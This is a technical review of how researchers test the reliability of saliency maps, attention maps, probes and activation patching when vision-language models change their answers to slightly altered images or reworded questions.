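Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, show why comparing a map of the original image with a map of the perturbed one can mislead. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, labelled correctly. For each one, they searched for a faint change that would alter the map as much as possible without changing the predicted label. They tested gradient maps, integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference input back through the layers.

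The search took up to 300 small steps and limited the change to any pixel value. One version was designed to reduce the importance of the originally highest-ranked pixels, another to move the map's centre as far as possible, and a third to concentrate the map on a chosen region. The network's confidence barely changed in these attacks. In one example, the network still correctly identified a trailer truck, but the map now highlighted a cloud above the truck.

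Random noise changed the details of the maps but left their overall shape largely intact. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8 units, less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000, for all three methods. That figure makes the maps seem more unstable than they look. The deliberate attacks changed the maps far more, and integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

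Ghorbani and colleagues trace the problem to curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. If S is the score and δ is a small change to the input, then

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. In a linear model H is zero, so the map never changes. In the example f = max(0, a + b − 1), all the curvature is at the bend. Moving a + b from 0.99 to 1.01 raises the output by only 0.01, but it switches both gradients from 0 to 1. Many small changes can also add up across pixels, as they do in adversarial examples, and maps of the small CIFAR-10 images were indeed harder to attack than maps of ImageNet photographs.

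The map can describe the network correctly both before and after the input changes, because the gradient itself changes. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore attribute the fragility to the network, not the method. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they also found that the direction that changes the map fastest tends to be nearly perpendicular to the direction that changes the prediction fastest, so the map can change while the prediction stays stable.

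A difference between two attribution maps doesn't explain a changed answer unless it is larger than, or different in kind from, the differences that occur when the answer stays the same. To measure those, we can use slightly altered versions of the same image that keep the original answer. Even an image whose answer can be flipped by a small change usually has plenty of them.

VLMs and vision transformers have further sources of instability. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) examines maps that decode each visual token's internal vector separately and assign the result to one cell of the patch grid. Each vector mixes information from a wider area, so the evidence for one object can appear as scattered fragments that depend on the grid. The map for one generated word can also resemble the maps for earlier words. To reduce the dependence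 on the grid, the method makes maps from several transformed versions of the image, aligns them with the original image, and combines them.

Training can also make attribution maps more stable. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains vision transformers to keep their attributions consistent under geometric changes to an image, such as mirroring. On 100 ImageNet classes, the paper's stability score rose from 0.14 to 0.27 for a medium-sized transformer and from 0.15 to 0.23 for a larger one, with a small loss of accuracy.

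### Does the map depend on the network?

A map can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests. One replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. In both tests, the maps should be very different if the method explains what the network learned.

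Gradients and GradCAM passed the randomization test because their maps changed when random values replaced the network's weights. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed, so they can't help anyone find a fault in those weights. Adebayo and colleagues compare these two methods to an edge detector, which draws plausible outlines of a bird without using a trained network.

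When the network was randomized, integrated gradients still showed the outline of the bird, because the method multiplies the gradients by the image. The ranking of pixels by the absolute value of their share also stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled, and the rank correlation with signs included dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The same problem affects a map computed from an original image to its shifted version. A shift mainly changes pixels along edges, so the map will trace the outlines of the butterflies whatever the network does. An investigator should therefore ignore how well the map matches the objects and look at the signed total for each region, then check that these totals change when the top layers are given random weights.

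*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of these tests depends on the images and the task. It builds images with two objects, only one of which determines the label, so the map should highlight that object. On these tasks, both ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation passed. This weakens the case for rejecting guided backpropagation in general, but if a map of the investigator's own images stays the same when the weights change, the result still counts against it. Passing also proves little, because meaningless noise would pass if it depended on the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a transformer designed to show each patch's contribution, and its maps changed greatly when the weights were randomized.

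### Do robust networks have better maps?

One response to fragile maps is to change the network. Training on adversarial examples, known as adversarial training, often produces gradient maps that show recognisable parts of the object where an ordinary network's map looks like noise. For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, there is a simple reason. If the score is w · x, the shortest change that flips the answer has length

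|w · x| / ‖w‖

The gradient is w, so this length also measures how closely the map matches the image. A more robust linear classifier must have a map that looks more like its input.

Etmann and colleagues tested whether this holds for deep networks. They made ResNet50 more robust by penalising steep gradients during training, and found that the median match between map and image rose with the median robustness. But they saw no correlation between the two across individual ImageNet photographs. The relationship held image by image only on MNIST, where the network behaves more like a linear one. So a more robust network may have better maps on average, but its map of any particular photograph may still be unreliable.

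Wang, Fredrikson and Datta offer a more geometric explanation, that a gradient map is most useful for explaining a decision when it points straight across the nearest boundary between two answers. They compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at the nearest boundary point they could find. The average distance between the two gradients was 8.48 in an ordinary ResNet50 and 0.41 in a robust version. Part of that drop may be due to smaller gradients in the robust network, which would bring any two maps closer together.

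The newest theory explains why adversarially trained networks have saliency maps with fewer highlighted pixels. When an attacker can change every pixel value slightly, the worst-case change in a linear score is proportional to the sum of the absolute slopes, so training against that attacker penalises this sum. Slopes of 1 and 0 get the same penalty as slopes of 0.5 and 0.5, whereas a penalty on squared slopes would be twice as large for the uneven pair. The network can therefore concentrate on a few pixels without increasing the penalty. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for two-layer networks, as the data and the network grow and the attack shrinks towards zero. The support for deep networks is experimental.

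Training networks to have readable gradients may also make them more robust. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020) found this effect on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. The target maps for the gradients came from an adversarially trained network, so the new networks may partly have copied its robustness. The researchers argue that copying doesn't fully explain the improvement, because smoothing the target maps increased robustness further.

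*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general benefit. It compares ordinary and adversarially trained networks on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), CIFAR-10, and ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. Each cell gives the value for ordinary training, then adversarial training. Sparsity is higher when fewer pixels dominate the gradient map. Output-side instability measures how much the map changes relative to the change in the logits, so lower is better.

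| Images | Accuracy | Sparsity | Output-side instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% → 79.9% | 0.54 → 0.74 | 11.03 → 13.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% → 80.5% | 0.49 → 0.68 | 2.33 → 2.55 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% → 70.8% | 0.51 → 0.53 | 2.74 → 2.88 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and steadier when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images, but it also raised output-side instability. Both can happen because this measure divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, and a robust network's logits change less under the same noise. The last column therefore shows that the maps can still change when the output hardly does, but it doesn't prove that they change more. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training reversed more than half of the increase in instability on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette, but almost none of it on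 CIFAR-10. The 65 participants in a study rated the maps from the blurred networks as more trustworthy, although people can trust a map that is wrong.

The benefit may not extend beyond images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that in other kinds of data, people may not recognise the patterns that survive adversarial training, and that explanations can become less faithful.

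Adversarial training produces a different network, with different weights and often lower accuracy, so a clear attribution map of that network doesn't explain why the original one changed its answer.

### Attention inside the marked region

Attention maps are appealing because a transformer already computes the weights they display. When the model updates a token with information from other tokens, these weights set how much of each token's vector to add, and they add up to 1. A map of the weights on the visual tokens seems to show which parts of the image the model is using.

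Sadanandan and Behzadan used such maps to study flips on chest X-rays in PSF-Med. For 200 samples from PadChest, they calculated the share of visual attention that fell inside boxes radiologists had drawn around the abnormal area. It averaged 8.4% when rewording the question flipped the answer and 14.2% when the answer held, a statistically significant difference. They suggest that the model flips because it isn't attending properly to the evidence.

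The difference is evidence of an association, but the size of the abnormality could also explain it. If attention were spread evenly over the image, a box covering 8% of it would receive 8% of the attention, and a box covering 14% would receive 14%. Small abnormalities are also harder to see, so the model would probably be less sure about them and flip its answer more often. Low attention inside the box and frequent flips would then both result from the abnormality's small size, without either causing the other.

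A fairer comparison would use the same image and box throughout. For each question, an investigator could compare the attention for paraphrases that flipped the answer with the attention for those that didn't. This would rule out differences in box size as an explanation, but the wording could still affect the attention and the answer separately.

Attention weights also leave out much of what determines the output, including the lengths of the vectors they multiply. A token with a weight of 0.5 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.05, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2. The map would highlight the first token, even though it contributes less. Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar point about older language networks, in which information could reach the output without passing through attention. Because the encoder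 mixes information between patches, attention to a token inside the box also isn't the same as attention to that part of the X-ray.

Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that attention is an imperfect guide to a model's reasoning and that counterfactual tests would give stronger evidence. They also point out that more attention to the abnormality wouldn't necessarily prevent flips. If a shadow on the X-ray is ambiguous, a model that attends to it closely may still answer "Is there a mass?" and "Could this be a nodule?" differently. Testing whether attention causes the flips would require changing the attention inside the network, with the image and question fixed, and checking whether the original answer returns.

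## Measuring and probing what changes inside the network

When an input changes, the vectors inside the network move, and the distance they move is called representation drift. Vectors can drift a long way without changing the answer, so distance alone can't explain why an answer changes. Probing tests something more specific, such as whether the vectors still encode that a picture contains two butterflies after the picture shifts.

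### Measuring the distance

Let h be an internal vector for the original input and h′ the corresponding vector for the perturbed input. The Euclidean distance between them is ‖h − h′‖. The cosine distance depends only on the angle between them:

1 − (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle, so it makes small movements look smaller than the angle itself does. A turn of 8.5 degrees gives a cosine distance of 0.011. A turn of 30 degrees is 3.5 times as large but gives a distance of 0.134, which is 12 times as large.

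The two vectors being compared must also have the same role in each run. Shifting an image changes what a given patch contains, and padding can change the number of visual tokens. Using the vector at the last token of the prompt avoids both problems. Typical vector lengths differ between layers, so an investigator needs to rescale Euclidean distances before comparing them across layers.

A distance is easier to interpret next to a baseline, such as the average distance between vectors for unrelated images. If a shift moves the vector by 0.01 and two unrelated images are typically 0.23 apart, the drift is about 4% of the baseline. The unrelated images should be paired with the same question, or the baseline will also include the effect of changing the question.

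Whether a change in the hidden state h flips the answer depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. At the last layer, leaving aside a rescaling step, the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit is w · h, where w is a fixed vector of weights. Suppose w is (1, 0) and h is (1.7, 20), so "yes" leads by 1.7. Moving h a distance of 10, to (1.7, 30), leaves the lead unchanged, while moving it a distance of only 2, to (−0.3, 20), flips the answer to "no".

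### Drift in vision-language models

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) studied eight models: four sizes of Qwen3-VL, two of LLaVA-OneVision and two of Google's Gemma 3. They used nearly the same image changes as Rosenfeld and colleagues, but their overlays named an option the model had not chosen, as in "Answer is B". They counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer.

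The main results are for Qwen3-VL-2B on SEED-Bench, from four runs of 3,500 images each. For 37.6% of images, at least one change flipped the answer. The table compares flip rates with drift in the last layer of the language model. The third column gives the cosine distance at the last token of an open-ended prompt, before the model writes anything. The last column gives the drift in the average vector of the model's free-form answer, as a percentage of the distance between unrelated images.

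| Change | Flip rate | Drift before answering | Drift in written answer, % of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 6.2% | 0.011 | 4.1% |
| Pad or crop | 6.5% | 0.012 | 4.6% |
| Shrink | 7.9% | 0.016 | 4.8% |
| Shrink, then pad | 8.0% | 0.019 | 5.7% |
| Rotate | 12.2% | 0.037 | 8.8% |
| Overlay naming an option | 19.2% | 0.134 | 77.7% |

Wani and colleagues conclude that a model can keep its answer while its vectors move almost as far as they would for an unrelated image. The 77.7% average doesn't establish this, because it includes cases in which the answer changed. It was also measured from the written answer, where different wording can move the vector even if the meaning stays the same. The standard deviation was 88.6 percentage points, so the effect varied widely between overlays. The drift before answering is better evidence that overlays affect how the model processes the input, but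 the paper gives no unrelated-image baseline for it.

The 77.7% figure also seems specific to the smallest Qwen model. In Gemma-3-4B, overlays moved the written-answer vector by 18% of the baseline, slightly less than rotation did (20%).

Overlays affect answers mainly through the meaning of their text. Random text of similar length changed 6.4% of answers, and an empty box changed 4.3%. When the model's first answer was correct, an overlay naming a wrong option made it wrong only 10.7% of the time. When its first answer was wrong, overlays corrected it 22% of the time. Only one in three of those overlays named the right option, so always following them would have corrected 33% of the answers. The overlays achieved two thirds of that maximum, which means they had much more influence when the first answer was wrong. Wani and colleagues instead interpret the shortfall from 33% as a sign of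 resistance.

### Comparing flips with unchanged answers

Comparing input changes that flip the answer with changes that don't is a direct test of whether drift matters. Rosenfeld and colleagues did this for hundreds of inputs, using one perturbed version of each kind per input. They measured each version's Euclidean distance from the original at every layer and rescaled the distances within each layer.

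On average, the version that flipped the answer moved the vectors at least as far at every layer as the version that didn't. For image changes, the gap between the two versions narrowed in the last layers, where Rosenfeld and colleagues had expected it to be large. For rewording, the gap narrowed and then widened again near the output.

The narrowing is less surprising if a flip depends mainly on direction, as in the example with w. Much of the final vector also has nothing to do with "yes" or "no", so the movement that flips the answer can be a small part of the total distance. An investigator could also measure the part of the drift that lies along w. Comparisons need changes of the same type and strength. If one picture flips under a rotation but not under a four-pixel shift, the rotation may cause more drift simply because it is a bigger change.

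### Do larger models drift less?

In the SEED-Bench results of Wani and colleagues, larger models were usually more accurate but not more stable.

| Model | Accuracy | Flip rate with overlays | Vulnerability, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 19.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 27.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 19.6% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.1% | 34.3% | 54.7% |
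| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 8.7% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 20.3% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 31.6% | 67.1% |

The 32B result is doubtful because that model was 20 points less accurate than the much smaller 8B one. Wani and colleagues attribute the drop to their scoring method and don't rely on that model. The smallest LLaVA model may be stable for the wrong reason, since its accuracy is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The comparison between the two Gemma models is more convincing. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, every larger Qwen3-VL model was also less stable than the 2B model.

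They also report that the vectors of the larger Gemma drift further, but its vectors for unrelated images are also further apart. Shifting the image moved the written-answer vector by 0.024 in the 4B model and 0.033 in the 12B model. The baseline distances between unrelated images were 0.229 and 0.314, so the drift was 10.5% of the baseline in both models. Rotation moved the vector by 20% of the baseline in the smaller model and 18% in the larger. Only overlays, at 18% and 21%, caused clearly more relative drift in the larger model. The larger Gemma changes its answers more often, but ordinary image changes don't move these vectors further relative to the baseline.

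### Differences between neighbouring patches

The average distance between vectors can hide changes in how they vary across the image. Dirichlet energy measures this local variation. If z_i is the vector for patch i, the energy is

E = Σ ‖z_i − z_j‖², summed over all pairs of neighbouring patches

Suppose each patch in a 2-by-2 grid has a single number, with 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 3 in the bottom row. Two of the four neighbouring pairs differ by 2, so the energy is 8. Adding 5 to every number moves the representation by 10 but leaves the energy at 8. Changing the 3 to a 1 moves the representation by 2 but reduces the energy to zero.

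In Qwen3-VL-2B, the average energy rose by 10 after a shift, but fell by 34 after an overlay and by 73 after a rotation. The standard deviations were 67, 60 and 100, so individual images varied widely. Wani and colleagues report larger changes in energy when the answer flipped, but the differences were small. For shifts, the average rise was 15 among flips and 10 overall. For rotations, the average fall was smaller among flips, at 67 compared with 73 overall.

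The sign of the energy change also depends on the model and dataset, since rotation raised the energy in Gemma-3-4B on MMMU. Among flipped answers, energy change and drift correlated at only 0.06 to 0.15 for the three input changes with published figures. Energy therefore seems to measure something different from drift, but it is a weak guide to which answers will flip. Doubling every vector also quadruples the energy, and a larger image has more neighbouring pairs. Dividing by the number of pairs and the average squared length of the vectors would make comparisons fairer.

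### Fine detail and coarse shapes

A small image change can affect both coarse shapes and fine detail. Image researchers call brightness that varies slowly across the picture low-frequency, and sharp edges and fine textures high-frequency. Wani and colleagues used 400 SEED-Bench images to test whether Qwen3-VL-2B depends mainly on low frequencies.

- They added random noise limited to low frequencies, high frequencies or neither. About half of the answers changed in each case.
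- They removed more and more of the high or low frequencies. Both caused flips, and the margin usually shrank gradually beforehand.
- They searched for adversarial changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The success rate was 81% with no limit on frequency, 79% with low frequencies and 82% with high ones.

The adversarial results are good evidence that the model is vulnerable at both ends of the range. The noise result is harder to believe because, in a separate check on 100 images, ordinary random noise changed only 2.9% of the same model's answers, compared with 8.0% for blur and 7.4% for JPEG compression. Different images and noise strengths may explain part of the gap between the two noise results. Running the same procedure with the noise set to zero would show whether another part of the procedure changes the answers.

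None of these experiments shows where a flip starts. Wani and colleagues measured drift only in the last layer of the language model and didn't trace it to the encoder, the connector or a particular layer. Because a 16-pixel shift is a different fraction of the image in models that resize it differently, they compare the ranking of the effects across model families, not their exact sizes.

### What a linear probe can show

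A linear probe tests whether a simple rule can recover a fact from an internal vector. To test for two butterflies, an investigator runs the frozen network on many labelled pictures, saves a vector h from each run, and fits weights v and a constant b so that

P(two butterflies) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v · h + b))

is high for pictures with two butterflies and low for the rest. High accuracy on new pictures means that the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

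A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success, because the information may be present in a more complicated form than the probe can detect, or the investigator may have discarded it before fitting the probe. Many studies average the vectors of all patches, which loses some of the information about where things are. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 frozen encoders this way and warns that a score near chance doesn't mean the information is absent.

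A probe's success is also limited evidence about the network. The probe may find information that the rest of the network never uses, or it may learn the task from its own training examples. More powerful probes make the second problem worse, because a probe that is itself a small neural network can compute a fact that the vector doesn't encode directly.

### The Visual Sensitivity Index

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, combined probes with a measure of how much the output responds to blur. Software finds the main object named in the question, marks its outline in the picture and blurs that region. The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the blur:

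VSI = Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

Here p_k is the probability of token k with the clear image and q_k is its probability with the blurred one. If the probabilities don't change, the index is zero. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and "no" is the only alternative, the index is 0.12.

Zhang calls a question insensitive if its index is below 0.05. Across six VLMs and three benchmarks, 40% to 97% of questions were insensitive. The share was usually lowest on POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, and highest on HallusionBench, which includes many charts and diagrams.

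That threshold can hide large changes in the logits when the model starts out confident. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.999 to 0.95, the index is 0.046, which counts as insensitive, even though the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits falls by 4.0, from 6.9 to 2.9.

An answer that doesn't change after blurring may also be correct. About half of POPE's questions ask about an object that isn't in the picture, so there is no relevant region to blur and the answer should stay "no". The software still found a region for more than 97% of POPE questions, so it must have blurred something else for many of the questions about absent objects. If the object is in the picture, it may still be recognizable when blurred, as a spoon might be.

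Blurring the whole image, rather than only the region that the software chose, reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's share of insensitive answers from 41.5% to 6.0% on 200 questions. The model was using the image, but often not that region.

Different models tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. Zhang concludes that insensitivity is a property of the questions, and suggests that it comes from how most vision encoders are trained. A simpler possible explanation is that all six models received the same blurred images. If the software blurred the wrong region, no model's answer should have changed.

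Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote repeated nonsense on 333 of 500 POPE questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so on 141. Zhang excluded these replies when calculating accuracy but kept them when measuring sensitivity.

The index gave mixed results as a warning sign for wrong answers. AUROC, a standard score, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the index scored 0.85 on mathematics questions and 0.87 on science questions, but these sets had only 34 and 46 questions. On the three main benchmarks, typical scores were 0.45 to 0.60, and the model's own confidence was the best signal in 10 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark.

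### How large is the gap between encoder and output?

Zhang next tested whether the encoders represent blur that the output doesn't reflect, using 83 images on which Qwen3-VL-8B had an index below 0.05. For each model, Zhang trained a linear probe on the vision encoder's last layer to distinguish blurred images from clear ones. The reported gap is the probe's accuracy minus the share of answers whose first token changed. The last column corrects for guessing.

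| Model | Probe accuracy | Answers changed | Reported gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73% | 2% | 71 points | 44 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76% | 6% | 70 points | 47 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 74% | 8% | 66 points | 40 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72% | 6% | 66 points | 38 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79% | 11% | 68 points | 47 points |
| Idefics3-8B | 75% | 8% | 67 points | 42 points |

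The correction is necessary because the two percentages have different baselines. A probe that learned nothing would be right half the time, while an output that never responded would change 0% of the time, so the reported gap would be 50 points even if the encoder held no information. Schmalfuss and colleagues use the same correction for chance agreement. With two options, it is twice the accuracy minus 1, so 73.4% accuracy corresponds to detecting about 47% of cases.

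The remaining gap of 38 to 47 points is still between two different tasks, because the probe has to detect blur and the model has to answer a question about the picture. An encoder could register that part of an image is blurred without representing the number of butterflies in it. A model that still recognises the spoon should also keep its answer, however obvious the blur is.

The choice of images widens the gap. Zhang picked images for which Qwen3-VL-8B's output had barely changed, so its 2% was almost bound to be low. The results for the other five models are fairer. On images where the output changed more, the probes detected blur with 86% to 91% accuracy. Zhang takes this as evidence that the probes work, but it also suggests that the blur was weaker or covered less of the picture in the images where the output barely changed.

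The experiment shows that encoders often register changes that don't alter the answer, but not that the language model ignores the fact it needs. Zhang acknowledges that the test doesn't locate the problem inside the language model.

### Controls for probing

Several controls would make a result like this easier to interpret.

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Retrain the probe on shuffled labels | Whether its score is better than chance for that amount of data |
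| Probe a network with random weights | Whether training the network made the information easier to recover |
| Keep every version of an image in the same part of the data | Whether the probe has memorised particular images |
| Blur an unrelated region of the same size | Whether the output responds to the evidence or to any blur |
| Probe for the fact in the question | Whether the vectors encode what the model needs |
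| Train the same probe on the language model's last layer | Whether the information reaches the output |

Zhang used the third control. The 3D reasoning study used the first, retraining each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers to find the range of scores that chance would produce. *A failure of Imagination* included a random-model control and compared VLMs with text-only language models. Probes for visual structure did about equally well on the VLMs and the text-only models, so a good probe score doesn't prove that a model learned the information from images.

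Probes can also be tested on harder examples than a random split provides. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained probes to recover the coordinates of points in charts, then tested them on combinations of coordinates absent from training, so a probe that had memorised whole positions would fail.

The fifth control is the most important one for a changed answer, and several studies have probed for the fact itself.

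### Probing for the fact in the question

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to name and count objects, with shuffled labels as a control. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Task | Probe on encoder | Probe on connector | Probe on language model's output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 98.0% | 97.5% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
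| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 27.3% |
| Counting from 1 to 4 | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

The drop for breeds and species is large, but the comparison favours the probe. The probe was trained to identify which vectors belong to a basset hound, while the VLM had to have learned the name already. Chandhok and colleagues found that only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples were about dog breeds, so the gap may mean the model never learned to connect the picture with the name. Counting is a better test because the model has certainly learned the numbers from 1 to 4, and the gap there is only 12 points.

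For spatial relations, such as whether a dog is above or below a bench, probes on the encoders were right only about half the time. Chandhok and colleagues attribute this to the encoders, but their probes used the average of the patch vectors, which may have removed information about position. They also show examples in which LLaVA's written answer was right and the probes were wrong. Unless those were lucky guesses, the encoder's output contained information that the probes did not detect.

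In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) mostly avoided training a probe. In one task, the model must find which of four marked points in a second picture matches a marked point in the first. They compared the encoder's patch vectors at those points and picked the most similar pair. With the encoder DINOv2, this method was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 17.0% for a vision-language model (VLM) built on the same encoder and 25.1% for that VLM with a blank image. The direct method had an advantage because it received the positions of the points, while the VLM had to find the letters marking them.

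The information seemed to survive inside the vision-language model (VLM), since the same method worked on vectors from the connector and most layers of the language model. Fu and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples, changing the same number of weights each time. On most tasks, tuning the language model helped more than tuning either of the other parts. The VLMs they tested use an older language model, Vicuna, so the gap may be smaller in newer VLMs.

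Information about the image can also change as it passes through the language model. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information useful for outlining objects built up over the first two thirds of the layers and then dropped steeply. Takishita, Gala and colleagues argue in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* that the language model can make up for some weaknesses in the encoder.

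The closest test of the fact in question is in Zhou, Zhang and Wang's *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026). They used pictures like the five-legged puma, in which the true count differs from the familiar one. For each layer of the language model, they trained a small neural network to recover a count from 1 to 9 at the last token of the prompt. They trained these networks on ordinary photographs in which the model had counted correctly.

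They then looked at errors in which the model gave the familiar count. In 49.8% of these errors for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 62.5% for the 7B version, the probe gave the true count a probability above one half at some intermediate layer. They counted only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on new photographs. So the true count had often reached the token from which the model starts its answer. But checking many layers makes it more likely that the probability will exceed one half by chance in at least one of them, so it would help to know how often this happened for a count that was neither true nor familiar.

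Zhou and colleagues also compared 197 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. For each pair, they measured how far the alteration moved the probe's estimate toward the true count and how far it moved the model's logits. In layers 12 to 23 of the 3B model, one standard deviation more movement in the probe went with only 0.12 more in the logit difference, compared with 0.88 in layers 24 to 35. Some increase is expected because the last layers are closest to the output, so the weak relationship in the middle layers is more informative. However, the probes became accurate only after layer 16.

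For the butterfly picture, an investigator could train probes for the number of butterflies at several points and apply them to the original and the shifted image. Here are some invented probabilities of "two":

| Where the probe reads | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Connector | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Language model, layer 14 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Language model, layer 27 | 0.93 | 0.20 |

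In these results, the encoder kept the count, so the fault probably lies between layers 14 and 27. If the probability had already dropped to 0.20 at the encoder, the patch grid would be a more likely cause. The last row is harder to interpret because a probe so close to the output may be detecting the model's "no" answer rather than a count of butterflies. Testing whether the model uses the count at layer 14 requires changing the count there and checking whether the answer changes.

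## Finding the internal features that cause a changed answer

Activation patching can test whether the answer depends on the information a probe finds. An investigator runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the same part from a run on another input, and measures how much the answer changes.

### Patching one input with another

The method needs two inputs that get different answers, such as the butterfly picture and its shifted copy. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) describes a procedure for attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that move information between tokens. The procedure also works for other components.

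1. Run the model on the original input, save its internal vectors, and record g, the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit.
2. Run it on the perturbed input and record g again.
3. Choose a component, such as one attention head or one layer's output at one token.
4. Run the perturbed input again, but replace that component's output with the one saved in step 1. Let the rest of the network run as usual.
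5. Calculate how much of the difference came back:

recovery = (g_patched − g_perturbed) / (g_original − g_perturbed)

Suppose g is 1.7 for the original picture and −1.3 for the shifted one. If patching raises the second value to 0.8, the recovery is 2.1/3.0, or 70%, and the answer returns to "yes". A recovery of 40% would leave g at −0.1, so the answer would still be "no".

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) patch in both directions and also ablate components by setting their outputs to zero. Patching tests whether a component is enough to bring an answer back, while ablation tests whether the model needs that component.

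Replacing the vectors of all tokens at any one layer makes the rest of the run a copy of the original run, so the recovery is always 100%. Useful patches therefore replace only a small part of the activations.

Studies differ in how they make the second input. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough random noise to the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time. This identifies components that carry visual information in general. *V-SEAM* (2025) makes a more specific comparison by editing an attribute, an object or a relation in the picture. An investigator explaining a changed answer already has the right second input, which is the perturbed input that changed the answer.

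### Splitting a vector into features

A layer's vector holds many kinds of information at once, so a successful patch doesn't reveal which of them mattered. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the vector into features that an investigator can test one at a time. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define it with two formulas:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the internal vector, f lists the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The function σ sets a strength to zero if it falls below a learned threshold. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction is a sum of directions multiplied by their strengths, plus a constant. Training minimises

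‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises using many features. The SAE that Sadanandan and Behzadan applied to MedGemma-4B turns 2,560 numbers into 16,384 features, of which about 77 are active at each token.

To test one feature's role in a flip, let Δf be its strength for the reworded question minus its strength for the original, and let d be its direction. The patched vector is

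x_patched = x_reworded − Δf · d

Suppose x_reworded is (4, 7), d is (0.6, 0.8), and the feature rose from 0 to 5. Subtracting 5d, which is (3, 4), leaves (1, 3). This undoes the feature's change without altering the rest of the vector, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. Sadanandan and Behzadan also tried replacing the whole vector with a reconstruction, and the results of their control experiments varied 2.4 times as much as with subtraction.

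### Feature 3818 in MedGemma

Sadanandan and Behzadan studied the 158 MedGemma-4B flips in FlipBank. The answer went from "yes" to "no" in 94 cases and from "no" to "yes" in 64. For each pair of questions, they compared the features at the last token in layer 17 of 34. Feature 3818 was consistently among the features that changed most, and the size of its change correlated with the change in the margin (0.71).

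To learn what the feature responds to, they asked about the same image in different ways.

| Wording | Strength of feature 3818 |
|---|---|
| "Is there evidence of X?" | 302–386 |
| "Is X present?" | 280–340 |
| "Can you see X?" | 0–50 |
| "Does this show X?" | 0–50 |

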